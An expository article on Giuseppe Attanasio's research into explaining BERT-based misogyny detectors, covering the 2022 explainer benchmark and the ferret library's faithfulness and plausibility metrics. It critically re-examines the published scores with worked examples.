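# Giuseppe Attanasio on testing model explanations: the ferret library and the misogyny-detection benchmark

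## How a text classifier's decision can be explained

Social media companies use text classifiers to find hateful posts because there is far more text than their staff could read. These classifiers label each post, for example as misogynous or not misogynous, without giving a reason. In his doctoral thesis, *Dissecting Deep Language Models*, Giuseppe Attanasio (2022) gives the example of a detector that flags "Girl, I adore you" as misogynous because of the word "Girl", which often appears in abuse of women. It is harder for a reader to work out that this word produced the label than to see that the label is wrong. Researchers have developed a family of methods for finding which words led to a decision, and Attanasio and his colleagues have tested whether people can trust them.

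Attanasio received his doctorate from the Politecnico di Torino in 2022 and then worked as a postdoctoral researcher in MilaNLP, the language-technology group at Bocconi University in Milan. He has held a research post at the Instituto de Telecomunicações in Lisbon since January 2024, according to his entry in Ciência Vitae, a Portuguese registry of researchers' CVs. He did most of his work on model explanations with others, chiefly Debora Nozza, Eliana Pastor, Dirk Hovy and Chiara Di Bonaventura.

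### Where the errors come from

The detectors are transformer classifiers. A transformer is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, each of which mixes every token's numbers with those of the other tokens, so the representation of "adore" comes to depend on the words around it. The best-known transformer is BERT. Its developers first trained it to fill in hidden words in a very large body of text. To make a misogyny detector, a researcher trains it further on a few thousand tweets labelled by people, and the resulting classifier gives each class a probability. Nobody can tell the reason for a decision by looking at the hundred million or so numbers that BERT has learned.

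Researchers often collect hateful tweets for the later round of training by searching for keywords, so some words appear in the training data mostly alongside abuse. The classifier can easily learn to treat these words as signs of abuse whatever their context, because doing so gets most of its training examples right. Attanasio calls this lexical overfitting. In "Girl, I adore you", the decision should ideally rest on "adore" and "you".

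Lexical overfitting to a word that refers to a group of people can lead to unintended bias. Lucas Dixon and colleagues introduced this term in 2018 for a classifier that performs better or worse on texts mentioning a particular group. Researchers usually test for it by filling templates such as "I love all ___" and "I hate all ___" with the names of different groups, so that every name appears equally often in hateful and harmless sentences, and then comparing error rates. One of Dixon's measures takes the absolute difference between the false-positive rate on sentences that mention a group and the rate on the whole test set, and adds up these differences over all the groups.

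Lexical overfitting and unintended bias overlap but are different. A film-review classifier that counts every "brilliant" as praise, even when it is sarcastic, overfits to a word but is not biased against any group. Error rates may show that a detector flags too many harmless posts about women, but finding which word led it to flag a particular post requires an explanation of that individual decision.

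### Which explanations are at issue

A local explanation covers a single prediction, while a global explanation describes the classifier's general behaviour, such as the vocabulary it associates with a class. Researchers also distinguish models that are inherently interpretable from models that need a post-hoc explanation. A small decision tree is inherently interpretable because a person can follow its branches from the input to the answer. A post-hoc method explains a trained model's prediction without changing the model.

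Some researchers, including Cynthia Rudin, prefer building interpretable models to explaining opaque ones after the fact. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against accepting the label "inherently interpretable" without checking it. Many people once thought that attention weights, the proportions in which a transformer mixes its tokens, offered a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on this. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, leave out inherently interpretable models because few practical language applications use them.

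Local, post-hoc token attribution gives each token a score for how much it pushed the model towards or away from a class. If the class is "misogynous", a positive score means the token pushed the model towards that label, and a negative score means it pushed the model away. A method that produces such scores is called an explainer. The misogyny benchmark covers plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion. The *ferret* library (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022) has LIME in place of Sampling-and-Occlusion.

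### Scores from gradients

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly. A word cannot change slightly, but the numbers in its embedding can, so the explainer computes the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to each of those numbers. The standard version of BERT uses 768 numbers per token, so the explainer has to reduce 768 gradients to a single score. One common way is to take the size of the gradient vector. The size is never negative, so it shows how sensitive the output is to a token but not the direction of the token's effect. Another way is to multiply each gradient by the corresponding embedding number and add up the products, which keeps the sign.

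A more serious weakness of gradients is that they can give no credit to an input that affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The output is 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$, so the value of $x$ made the difference. But the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so $x$ gets no credit. A classifier's output can be similarly flat when it is already almost certain of its label.

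Integrated Gradients, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up gradients along a route instead of taking one at the end. The user chooses a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any signal. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$ and accumulates the gradients on the way. For input number $i$ of a classifier $F$, the score is

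$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual text. Take the flat curve again, with a baseline of 0. The gradient is 1 over the first half of the route and 0 over the second, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance travelled, which is 2, gives a score of 1, the whole of the change. This is an instance of a general property called completeness: the scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over some 20 to 300 points. The sum should come close to the right total, and if it does not, the user should take more steps.

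Choosing a baseline for text is awkward. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend all-zero embeddings, which correspond to no possible text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero represents the limit of unimportance. A different baseline can give quite different scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each variable gets 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first variable gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second changes along the path from the baseline to (1, 1). Both calculations are correct, since each divides up the change from its own baseline.

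### Scores from altered texts

LIME, SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion need no gradients. They feed altered versions of the text to the classifier and record what happens to the probability. An example with invented numbers makes them easy to compare. Suppose the text is "adorable girl", and a detector gives these probabilities when some of the words are missing:

| Words left in the text | Probability of "misogynous" |
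|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| adorable | 0.05 |
| girl | 0.70 |
| adorable girl | 0.55 |

The simplest approach is occlusion, which removes one word at a time from the full text. Without "girl" the probability falls by 0.50, and without "adorable" it rises by 0.15, so the scores are 0.50 and −0.15. They add up to 0.35, but the probabilities for the full text and the empty one differ by 0.45. The two figures don't match because the words interact. "Adorable" lowers the probability by 0.15 next to "girl" but by only 0.05 on its own.

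LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour in the neighbourhood of one text. It makes many copies of the text with words deleted at random and gets the classifier's probability for each. It then gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original, and fits a linear model of the form

$$p \approx \phi_0 + \phi_1 z_1 + \phi_2 z_2$$

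where each $z$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The coefficients $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the scores. Suppose the full text has a weight of 1, each one-word copy 0.5 and the empty text 0.1. The best fit then gives "girl" 0.52 and "adorable" −0.13. With equal weights the scores would be 0.55 and −0.10. So the scores depend on how quickly the weights fall off, which is for the user to decide. Sundararajan and colleagues add that nothing guarantees that the sampled neighbourhood reaches beyond a flat stretch of the classifier's output, in which case LIME can miss a cause just as a plain gradient does.

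SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed in 2017, takes its rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In SHAP the tokens are the players and the prediction is the payoff. A token's score is the amount it adds to the prediction, averaged over every order in which the tokens could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

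Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ tokens, $S$ is any set of tokens without token $i$, and $v(S)$ is the classifier's output when only the tokens in $S$ are present. The fraction is the probability that exactly the tokens in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order.

Two words have two possible orders, each with a weight of 1/2. If "girl" comes first, it adds 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. If it comes after "adorable", it adds 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50. Its score is the average, 0.55. "Adorable" adds −0.05 when it comes first and −0.15 when it comes second, so its score is −0.10. The two scores add up to 0.45, the difference between the full text and the empty one. Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions together: the scores add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal scores, a player who never changes the outcome gets a score of zero, and the scores for a sum of games are the sums of the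 scores.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the classifier's output for every possible subset of tokens, and a tweet of 30 tokens has more than a billion subsets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. KernelSHAP, a common approximation, therefore tries a sample of subsets and fits a linear model to the results, much as LIME does. It weights the subsets so that a fit over all of them would give the exact Shapley values.

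Two explainers can both satisfy completeness and still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients with a Shapley-style average on a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, using the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, which is the smaller one all the way from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley method splits the credit equally. They admit that preferring one result to the other "seems somewhat subjective".

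Deleting words also produces odd texts. Removing two words from "Girl, I adore you" can leave a fragment such as "I you", which is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the output may be a poor guide to how the classifier treats real sentences. Sampling-and-Occlusion, from Xisen Jin and colleagues, addresses a related problem, that the effect of removing a word depends on the particular words next to it. To score "Girl", the method uses a language model to replace the nearby words, giving sentences such as "Girl, we miss you". For each sentence, it compares the classifier's output with "Girl" in place and with a blank instead, then averages the differences. A word scores highly if it changes the output in many contexts. The method therefore seems well suited to detecting lexical overfitting, which is reliance on a word whatever its context. However, the averaging can obscure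 an effect that depends on one exact phrase.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Each explainer builds in its own choices, so its scores need to be checked for both faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, which in practice usually means how well it agrees with the reasons a person would give. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that many authors confuse the two.

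Suppose a detector flags a post that contains both a slur and the word "girl", but only because of "girl". If an explainer highlights the slur, the moderator will find the explanation convincing, and the detector will go on flagging posts such as "Girl, I adore you". A faithful explanation would highlight "girl", which would strike the moderator as wrong and expose the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a more serious case, in which a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

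Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need it. They also argue that an explanation can help its users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at telling good predictions from bad ones, even though every highlight misdescribed what the classifier had relied on.

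Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they test for its consequences. Under one approach, an explainer should give the same explanation for two models that always make the same predictions. Under another, it should give similar explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs, which is difficult to apply to text because words cannot be changed by small amounts. The approach that matters most for Attanasio's work is the erasure test, in which researchers remove the tokens that the explainer ranks highest and measure how much the predicted probability changes. This test relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that tokens contribute independently of one another. They describe the assumption without endorsing it, and it fails even in the two-word example above.

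They also think researchers should ask whether an explainer is faithful enough to be useful for a given model, task or kind of text, rather than whether it is simply faithful or not. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can change between tasks or models.

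## Explanations read one by one: the 2022 misogyny study

Attanasio and colleagues presented the misogyny benchmark at a workshop in Dublin in May 2022, describing it as the first benchmark of explainers for hate speech detection. They read the explanations of individual sentences and concluded that those from SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion (SOC) are plausible and faithful, while those from gradients, Integrated Gradients and attention are not. They published every score, and the scores only partly support this conclusion.

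### How the study worked

The researchers trained two BERT models on tweets from Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI), two research competitions held in 2018 and 2020. The organisers had found the tweets by keyword search. The English model was trained on 4,000 tweets, 45% of them misogynous, and the Italian model on 5,000, 47% of them misogynous. On test sets of 1,000 tweets each, the English model reached a macro-F1 of 68.78 and the Italian model 79.79. Macro-F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, weights the two classes equally, and has a maximum of 100. The English model was therefore wrong fairly often, which gave the researchers many errors to explain.

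The paper contains explanations of seven texts. Two are English test tweets, reworded to protect the writers' privacy, and the other five are simple texts for probing the models' biases. All the scores concern the class "misogynous". The researchers rescaled each explainer's scores for a text so that their absolute sizes add up to 1. (The published rows sometimes fall short of 1, probably because BERT's markers for the start and end of a text take a share.)

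To check faithfulness, Attanasio and his co-authors ran the erasure test on one token at a time and recorded the change in the probability of "misogynous". They judged plausibility against their own expectations, as they explain in a footnote.

### Sentences about women and men

The English model labels the compliment "You are a smart woman" as misogynous. Each row below shows the change in probability when one word is removed, followed by the explainers' scores for that word.

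| Word | Change when erased | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | SOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | −0.001 | 0.11 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| are | +0.011 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| a | 0.000 | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| smart | +0.008 | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| woman | −0.476 | 0.27 | −0.20 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

Only "woman" matters much, and SHAP and SOC show this clearly. The plain gradient also ranks "woman" first, but only slightly ahead of "smart", which has almost no effect when erased. Integrated Gradients gives "woman" a negative score, which would mean the word pushed the model away from the label. The verdict looks right for this sentence.

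"Ann is in the kitchen" is less clear-cut. The model gives it a 0.53 probability of being misogynous, just enough for that label. Replacing "Ann" with "David" lowers the probability to 0.14. Erasing "Ann" instead lowers it by 0.40, and erasing "kitchen" by 0.24. The gradient ranks these two words first and second, with 0.25 and 0.21, and SHAP gives 0.27 to each. SOC gives "Ann" 0.28 but "kitchen" only 0.07, less than it gives "the". Attanasio and colleagues take the score for "kitchen" as a sign that the model has learned a stereotype. They may well be right, but they would need to test many more names and rooms to establish it.

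The scores for "David" are harder to justify. Erasing either name leaves the same fragment, "is in the kitchen", to which the model gives a probability of about 0.13. So adding "David" changes almost nothing, while adding "Ann" raises the probability by 0.40. Yet SHAP gives "David" a score of −0.29 and SOC gives it −0.25, as if the name had clearly lowered the probability. SHAP also considers versions with other words missing, and "David" may lower the probability in some of those. Rescaling also contributes, because it makes the scores add up to 1 however little the words matter.

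### Slurs

One of the test tweets, "You p*ssy boy", insults a man. Its correct label is "non-misogynous", but the model gives "misogynous" a probability of 0.78. BERT's tokenizer splits the slur into two tokens. Erasing the second lowers the probability by 0.36, while erasing the first lowers it by only 0.002. SOC and the gradient both rank the second token highest. SHAP wrongly ranks the first higher, giving it 0.52 and the second 0.28. Attanasio and colleagues still call this explanation faithful, because erasing either token lowers the probability.

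They did not merge the pieces of a word, arguing that nobody has shown that the model treats a word as a unit. A moderator would probably merge them anyway, getting 0.80 for the slur from SHAP and 0.54 from SOC, and would find the right word with either explainer.

The researchers followed this up on the whole English test set. The model wrongly flagged 93% of the non-misogynous tweets containing p\*ssy, compared with a false-positive rate of 49% for the full test set. They report a similar pattern for b\*tch and wh\*re but give no figures. This is the only result in the study based on many tweets. It is good evidence that the model overfits to slurs, but it does not favour one explainer over another, since all four gave the slur a positive score overall.

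The other tweet contains three slurs, s\*ck, d\*ck and b\*tch, and the model correctly gives it a probability of 0.90. Erasing b\*tch lowers the probability by 0.13, while erasing either of the other two changes it by less than 0.01. SOC still scores d\*ck at 0.26, close to its score of 0.29 for b\*tch, and SHAP scores s\*ck at 0.24. Here the researchers accept that the scores for s\*ck and d\*ck are not faithful.

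Integrated Gradients gives every word of this tweet a negative score, and the researchers say they can draw no conclusion from that. The scores should add up to the difference between the model's output for the tweet and its output for the baseline. If they do, the model must have scored the baseline as even more misogynous than the tweet. The paper does not give the baseline's output, so the choice of baseline could be the problem.

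### Attention as an explanation

Attention weights require no extra computation, but they are hard to interpret as explanations. A standard BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so it produces 144 separate tables of weights for a single sentence. The weights are never negative and are not tied to a class, so they cannot show whether a word pushes the prediction towards or away from "misogynous". After the first layer, they no longer correspond to single words either, because each position already holds a mixture of the words around it.

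Attanasio and colleagues looked at several of these tables for "You are a smart woman", where erasure had already pointed to "woman". In layer 3, attention from the whole sentence converges on "a" in one head but not in another. In layer 10, one head concentrates on "smart" and "woman". A reader who did not already know the answer would have no reason to trust one head over another.

They also tried effective attention, which removes the part of the weights that cannot affect a layer's output. The result usually looked the same as ordinary attention. Their third tool, Hidden Token Attribution, measures how much each original word contributes to the representation at each position in a later layer. In the lower layers, words contribute mainly to their own positions, while in the upper layers "smart" and "woman" contribute noticeably across the whole sentence. These patterns differ from the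 attention weights, so the weights do not reliably measure a word's contribution, even within a single head. The researchers saw similar problems in other examples and in Italian, and advise against using attention to explain BERT-based misogyny classifiers.

Their evidence supports a warning against reading raw attention maps by eye. They did not combine the attention heads into one score per word and run the erasure test on that score. Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, did something close to this by averaging the attention heads of the last layer. On English posts, attention was a better match than LIME or two gradient methods for the words that human annotators had marked. But they had trained that model to align its attention with the annotators' words, so the match is weak evidence about attention in an ordinary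 classifier.

### Words that act together

The hardest case for the erasure test is an Italian sentence, "p\*rca p\*ttana che gran pezzo di f\*ga", which the researchers translate loosely as "holy sh\*t what a nice piece of \*ss". The first two words form a vulgar interjection that is not in itself misogynous. The rest of the sentence is, but the model gives "misogynous" a probability of only 0.03. The published figures also give the approximate probabilities without one or both words of the interjection:

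| Words of the interjection left in | Probability of "misogynous" |
|---|---|
| both | 0.03 |
| p\*rca only | 0.83 |
| p\*ttana only | 0.97 |
| neither | 0.98 |

Together the two words reduce the probability almost to zero, while each has a small effect on its own. Removing either word breaks up the interjection, so the probability rises by about 0.95 without p\*rca and by 0.80 without p\*ttana. However, the two recommended explainers, SHAP and SOC, give p\*rca large negative scores (−0.69 and −0.56) and p\*ttana scores near zero (−0.01 and −0.07). Attanasio and colleagues count these explanations as faithful.

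A Shapley calculation for these two words, with the rest of the sentence left in place, would average each word's effect over both orders. If p\*ttana comes first, it changes the probability by −0.01, and if it comes second, by −0.80, for an average of about −0.41. The same calculation gives about −0.55 for p\*rca, so the two words would share the credit fairly evenly. The study's SHAP scores also depend on versions with the other five words missing, and the researchers used a fast approximation that treats words in groups. Either could explain the gap, but the published figures are not enough to tell which.

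Erasing the two words separately raises the probability by 0.95 and 0.80, a total of 1.75, but erasing both together raises it by only 0.95. The linearity assumption behind the test therefore fails for this example. One remedy is to score whole phrases. Jin, Wei and colleagues designed SOC for this purpose in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019), so that a phrase's score can differ from the sum of its words' scores. The misogyny study used SOC only on single tokens.

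The tweet with three slurs may involve the opposite kind of interaction. If any one slur is enough to trigger the label, the other two still trigger it when one is removed, so the erasure test finds no effect. Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, separate two meanings of "important". A word is sufficient if its presence secures the prediction whatever the other words are. It is necessary if changing it changes the prediction, and erasing a single token tests only for this.

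Measuring necessity alone can miss bias. In one of Balkır and colleagues' hate speech classifiers, "women" and "Muslims" had similar necessity scores in hateful sentences, 0.82 and 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their sufficiency scores were 0.29 and 0.81. When the researchers gave the classifier neutral or friendly sentences, it flagged 2% of those about women and 78% of those about Muslims.

### Whether only two explainers are reliable

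A rough test of an explainer is whether its largest score, ignoring the sign, falls on the token whose removal changes the probability most. In the published scores, the gradient and SOC each pass for six of the seven texts, SHAP for five and Integrated Gradients for two. Seven texts are too few to rank the explainers, and some of the margins are tiny, but the count doesn't support putting the plain gradient in the same class as Integrated Gradients. In his thesis Attanasio credits the verdict to "quantitative results", but the chapter has no average score for any explainer over the test set.

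The researchers' main complaint about the gradient is that its scores are all positive. They used Captum, a library of explanation methods, with its default parameters, which make its gradient function return absolute values. This probably explains the positive scores. The complaint is still fair. In the Italian sentence, the gradient correctly ranks the two words of the interjection highest, but a moderator couldn't tell from the scores that these words lower the probability.

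The reasoning also has a gap. Attanasio and colleagues write that gradients are commonly considered faithful because they directly measure how the output responds to the input, and they propose the erasure test for the other explainers. They then judge the gradient methods unfaithful largely because the scores are hard to interpret, which is closer to a complaint about plausibility than about faithfulness.

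The gradient did much better in a larger experiment. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artificial words in film reviews and Wikipedia comments so that those words decided the label. They trained BERT on the altered data and confirmed that it had learned to rely on them, so they knew which words an explainer ought to find. They tried three kinds of shortcut on each of three datasets. Ranking words by the size of the gradient put the planted words at the top with a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations, and 0.87 in the worst. One kind of shortcut used two words that decided the label only together, rather like the Italian interjection, and the gradient found those too.

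Integrated Gradients did much worse in the same experiment, though its results depended heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, its precision on BERT ranged from 0.29 to 0.59. With BERT's mask token, which stands for a hidden word, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.99 for explanations of the model's raw output and from 0.27 to 0.80 for explanations of the probability. Bastings and colleagues did not test SHAP or SOC, so their results cannot confirm or refute the recommendation of those two, but they make it hard to dismiss plain gradients for BERT.

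Qureshi and colleagues found that, on English posts, removing the words chosen by Integrated Gradients lowered the model's confidence more than removing those chosen by LIME, attention or another gradient method. But they had trained each model to fit its own explainer and left out SHAP and SOC, so their work is not a repeat of the 2022 study, though it gives reason to doubt that Integrated Gradients always fails on hate speech.

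Attanasio and colleagues call their work a starting point for debugging models and recommend pairing it with human evaluation. They warn that other researchers have found ways to manipulate gradient-based explanations, and that their own study simplifies misogyny to a yes-or-no label. For future work, they planned a systematic evaluation with human annotators, more kinds of explanation, and a closer look at the groups of texts on which models do worst.

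Annotators would judge plausibility, so the result would not depend on the researchers' own expectations. They could not settle faithfulness, for the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg give. Yadav, Kaushik and McDaid (2026) have since run a user study of this general kind. *User‐Based Evaluation of Explainability Techniques for Misogyny Detection in Code‐Mixed Hindi–English* evaluates three explanation techniques with users, partly through simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's output.

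## Explanations scored automatically: the ferret library

Reading explanations one at a time is slow, and readers' expectations bias their judgement. In May 2022, Attanasio, Pastor, Nozza and Di Bonaventura released the first version of ferret, a Python library that runs several explainers on the same prediction and scores each one. They demonstrated it a year later in Dubrovnik at EACL, a European computational linguistics conference. They argued that researchers had proposed many explainers but had no easy way to use and compare them.

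The library works with models from Hugging Face, a company whose online repository and *transformers* software are the usual way to share language models. It offers four explainers and six metrics through one interface, along with datasets with human rationales, including film reviews and the hate speech collection HateXplain.

### From a model to a table of scores

A user loads a classifier and its tokenizer from Hugging Face by name, then passes both to an object called `Benchmark`. The command `explain` runs every explainer on a given text and class. In the example in ferret's README, the text is "You look stunning!" and the model is a sentiment classifier for tweets. The output is a table with a column for each token and a row for each version of each explainer. The four explainers produce six rows. LIME and SHAP have one each, while plain gradients and Integrated Gradients have two each,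 one with and one without multiplying by the token's embedding.

The rows often differ, so the second command, `evaluate_explanations`, scores each explainer on each metric, and the user can pick the explanation that scores best. For a new text, the user normally gets only the three faithfulness metrics, because the three plausibility metrics require a human rationale. For a dataset that has rationales, another command explains a batch of samples and averages each of the six metrics across them.

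### How ferret measures faithfulness

Two of the metrics are erasure tests that Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020 in a benchmark called ERASER. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives the chosen class for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the set of tokens that the explanation picks out as important. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

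where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those tokens. Comprehensiveness should be high, because deleting the words that mattered ought to lower the probability. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be low, because those words alone ought to give nearly the same probability as the full text.

Explainers score every token but do not select a set, so ferret has to make one. It drops the tokens with negative scores and takes the top 10% of the rest as $r$, then the top 20%, and so on up to 100%. The final figure is the average over these ten steps.

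An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose a detector gives these probabilities of "misogynous" for "Relax, silly girl" and its fragments:

| Words left in the text | Probability of "misogynous" |
|---|---|
| Relax, silly girl | 0.80 |
| silly girl | 0.85 |
| Relax, girl | 0.65 |
| Relax, silly | 0.30 |
| girl | 0.60 |
| silly | 0.25 |
| Relax | 0.10 |
| none | 0.10 |

Explainer A ranks "girl" first and "silly" second, and gives "Relax" a negative score. If fractions of a word are rounded up, the first five steps use "girl" alone and the last five use both words. Deleting "girl" lowers the probability by 0.50 and deleting both words lowers it by 0.70, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. Keeping only "girl" lowers the probability by 0.20 and keeping only the two words raises it by 0.05, so sufficiency is 0.075. Explainer B ranks "silly" above "girl" and is otherwise the same. Its comprehensiveness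 is 0.425 and its sufficiency is 0.25, so A scores better on both.

Because of this averaging, an explainer can score better by leaving out whether a word raised or lowered the probability. Suppose explainer C ranks the words exactly as A does but never gives negative scores, like the gradient in the misogyny study. "Relax" then stays in the ranking, and the last four steps delete or keep the entire text. C's comprehensiveness is 0.64 and its sufficiency is 0.045, both better than A's, although C doesn't show that "Relax" lowered the probability.

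The third faithfulness metric compares the explainer's ranking with leave-one-out scores, which come from deleting one token at a time. It turns the misogyny study's erasure test into a number. Kendall's correlation coefficient $\tau$ is the number of token pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1. In the example, deleting "girl" lowers the probability by 0.50, deleting "silly" lowers it by 0.15, and deleting "Relax" raises it by 0.05. Explainer A puts all three pairs in that order and scores 1, while Explainer B reverses one pair and scores 1/3.

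### How ferret measures plausibility

The other three metrics compare an explanation with a human rationale. For two of them, ferret selects only the explanation's highest-scoring tokens. Intersection-over-union is the number of tokens in both the selection and the rationale, divided by the number in either. Token F1 combines precision, the share of selected tokens that annotators also marked, with recall, the share of annotators' tokens that were selected. If the selected tokens are "Relax" and "girl" and annotators marked "silly" and "girl", intersection-over-union is 1/3 and F1 is 1/2.

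For a single text, these two numbers rank explainers identically, since F1 always equals $2I/(1+I)$, where $I$ is the intersection-over-union. The area under the precision-recall curve adds information because it takes in the explainer's whole ranking of tokens. It summarises precision and recall across every possible cut-off, so nobody has to decide how many tokens count as the answer.

All three reward agreement with people, whatever the classifier did, so a faithful explanation of a badly reasoned decision scores poorly.

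### The two case studies

Attanasio and colleagues first use ferret to examine a sentiment classifier's misreading of "Great movie for a great nap!" as praise. The output printed in the paper gives "positive" a probability of 0.92, although the paper's prose misdescribes this. SHAP scores 0.41 on comprehensiveness, meaning that deleting the words it ranks highest lowers the probability to about 0.51 on average. It scores 0.09 on sufficiency, meaning that keeping only those words leaves the probability at about 0.83. Its correlation with leave-one-out is 0.43.

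The correlation of 0.43 looks weak. If the tokenizer splits the sentence into seven tokens, the two rankings put 15 pairs of tokens in the same order and 6 in the opposite order. But leave-one-out is a doubtful standard for this sentence, because "great" occurs twice and deleting one leaves the other in place, so a low correlation could come from a flaw in either ranking.

The second case study uses HateXplain, a set of social media posts in which annotators marked the words behind their labels. SHAP gave the most faithful explanations and the plain gradient the most plausible ones, but these results are averages over only ten posts. On a metric that runs from 0 to 1, a single post can move such an average by as much as 0.1, so narrow leads mean little. Ten posts and one sentence are too little evidence for the abstract's conclusion that specific methods "provide consistently better explanations".

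The gradient's result is at odds with the misogyny study, in which three of the same researchers had judged gradient explanations neither plausible nor faithful. However, the two judgments used different criteria. In the earlier study, the researchers compared explanations with their own expectations and objected that the gradient's scores were all positive. The plausibility metrics in ferret depend on which tokens score highest, and a human rationale contains only words that support the label, so an explainer isn't penalized for leaving out the sign. The model and the data also differed. Ten posts are too few to establish that the gradient is the most plausible explainer for hate speech, but they do suggest that the earlier rejection was too sweeping, as did the planted-word experiment of Bastings and colleagues.

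### Scores that depend on fragments

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both require the classifier to judge fragments such as "Relax, silly", although it was trained on whole posts. Sara Hooker and colleagues raised this problem in 2019. The probability may fall after a deletion because an important word is gone, or because the input no longer resembles anything in the training data. They proposed deleting the top-ranked features from the training data as well, retraining the model, and measuring how much worse it performs. Retraining exposes the model to such inputs, but Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues point out in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) that it also produces a different model from the one that needed explaining.

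Attanasio and colleagues acknowledge this objection in their ethics statement but do not answer it. They write that deleting words may produce inputs unlike those the model was trained on, that their metrics do not give a complete picture, and that they are working to add more.

Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness cancels $f(x)$, the classifier's prediction for the full text, and leaves $f(r) - f(x \setminus r)$. The difference between the two metrics therefore depends only on the classifier's predictions for two fragments of the text.

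Hsia and colleagues exploited this. They trained a BERT model to detect whether an input was a complete text, only the words an explainer had picked out, or the text with those words removed, and put this detector in front of an ordinary classifier. The combined system output full confidence in the label for the picked-out words alone and zero confidence for the remainder. Complete texts went to the classifier as usual, so their predictions did not change, and the explanations stayed mostly the same.

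On film reviews, the comprehensiveness of attention-based explanations rose from 0.18 to 0.89, and that of LIME from 0.38 to 0.82. The score for words picked at random rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above LIME's original 0.38. Sufficiency rose only slightly on this dataset because the original classifier was already 85.8% confident on average when given only the selected words. It was also 77.7% confident when given only the remaining words, which left much room to inflate comprehensiveness.

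Someone has to build such a system on purpose, so the trick is a concern for an auditor who accepts a company's faithfulness scores as evidence, but not for a developer who uses ferret to compare explainers on an unaltered model. The experiment also matters to honest users, because two classifiers can agree on every real text and still get very different scores if they treat fragments differently. Ordinary training does not control how a classifier treats fragments.

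### Searching for the best score

If comprehensiveness and sufficiency measured the quality of an explanation, a program could search for the word ranking with the best score and present that as the explanation, and nobody would need LIME or SHAP. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, used beam search to do this for a RoBERTa model, a relative of BERT, that classifies sentences from film reviews. The program tries each word as the most important, keeps the 100 most promising candidates, tries each remaining word in second place, and continues until it has ranked every word in the sentence.

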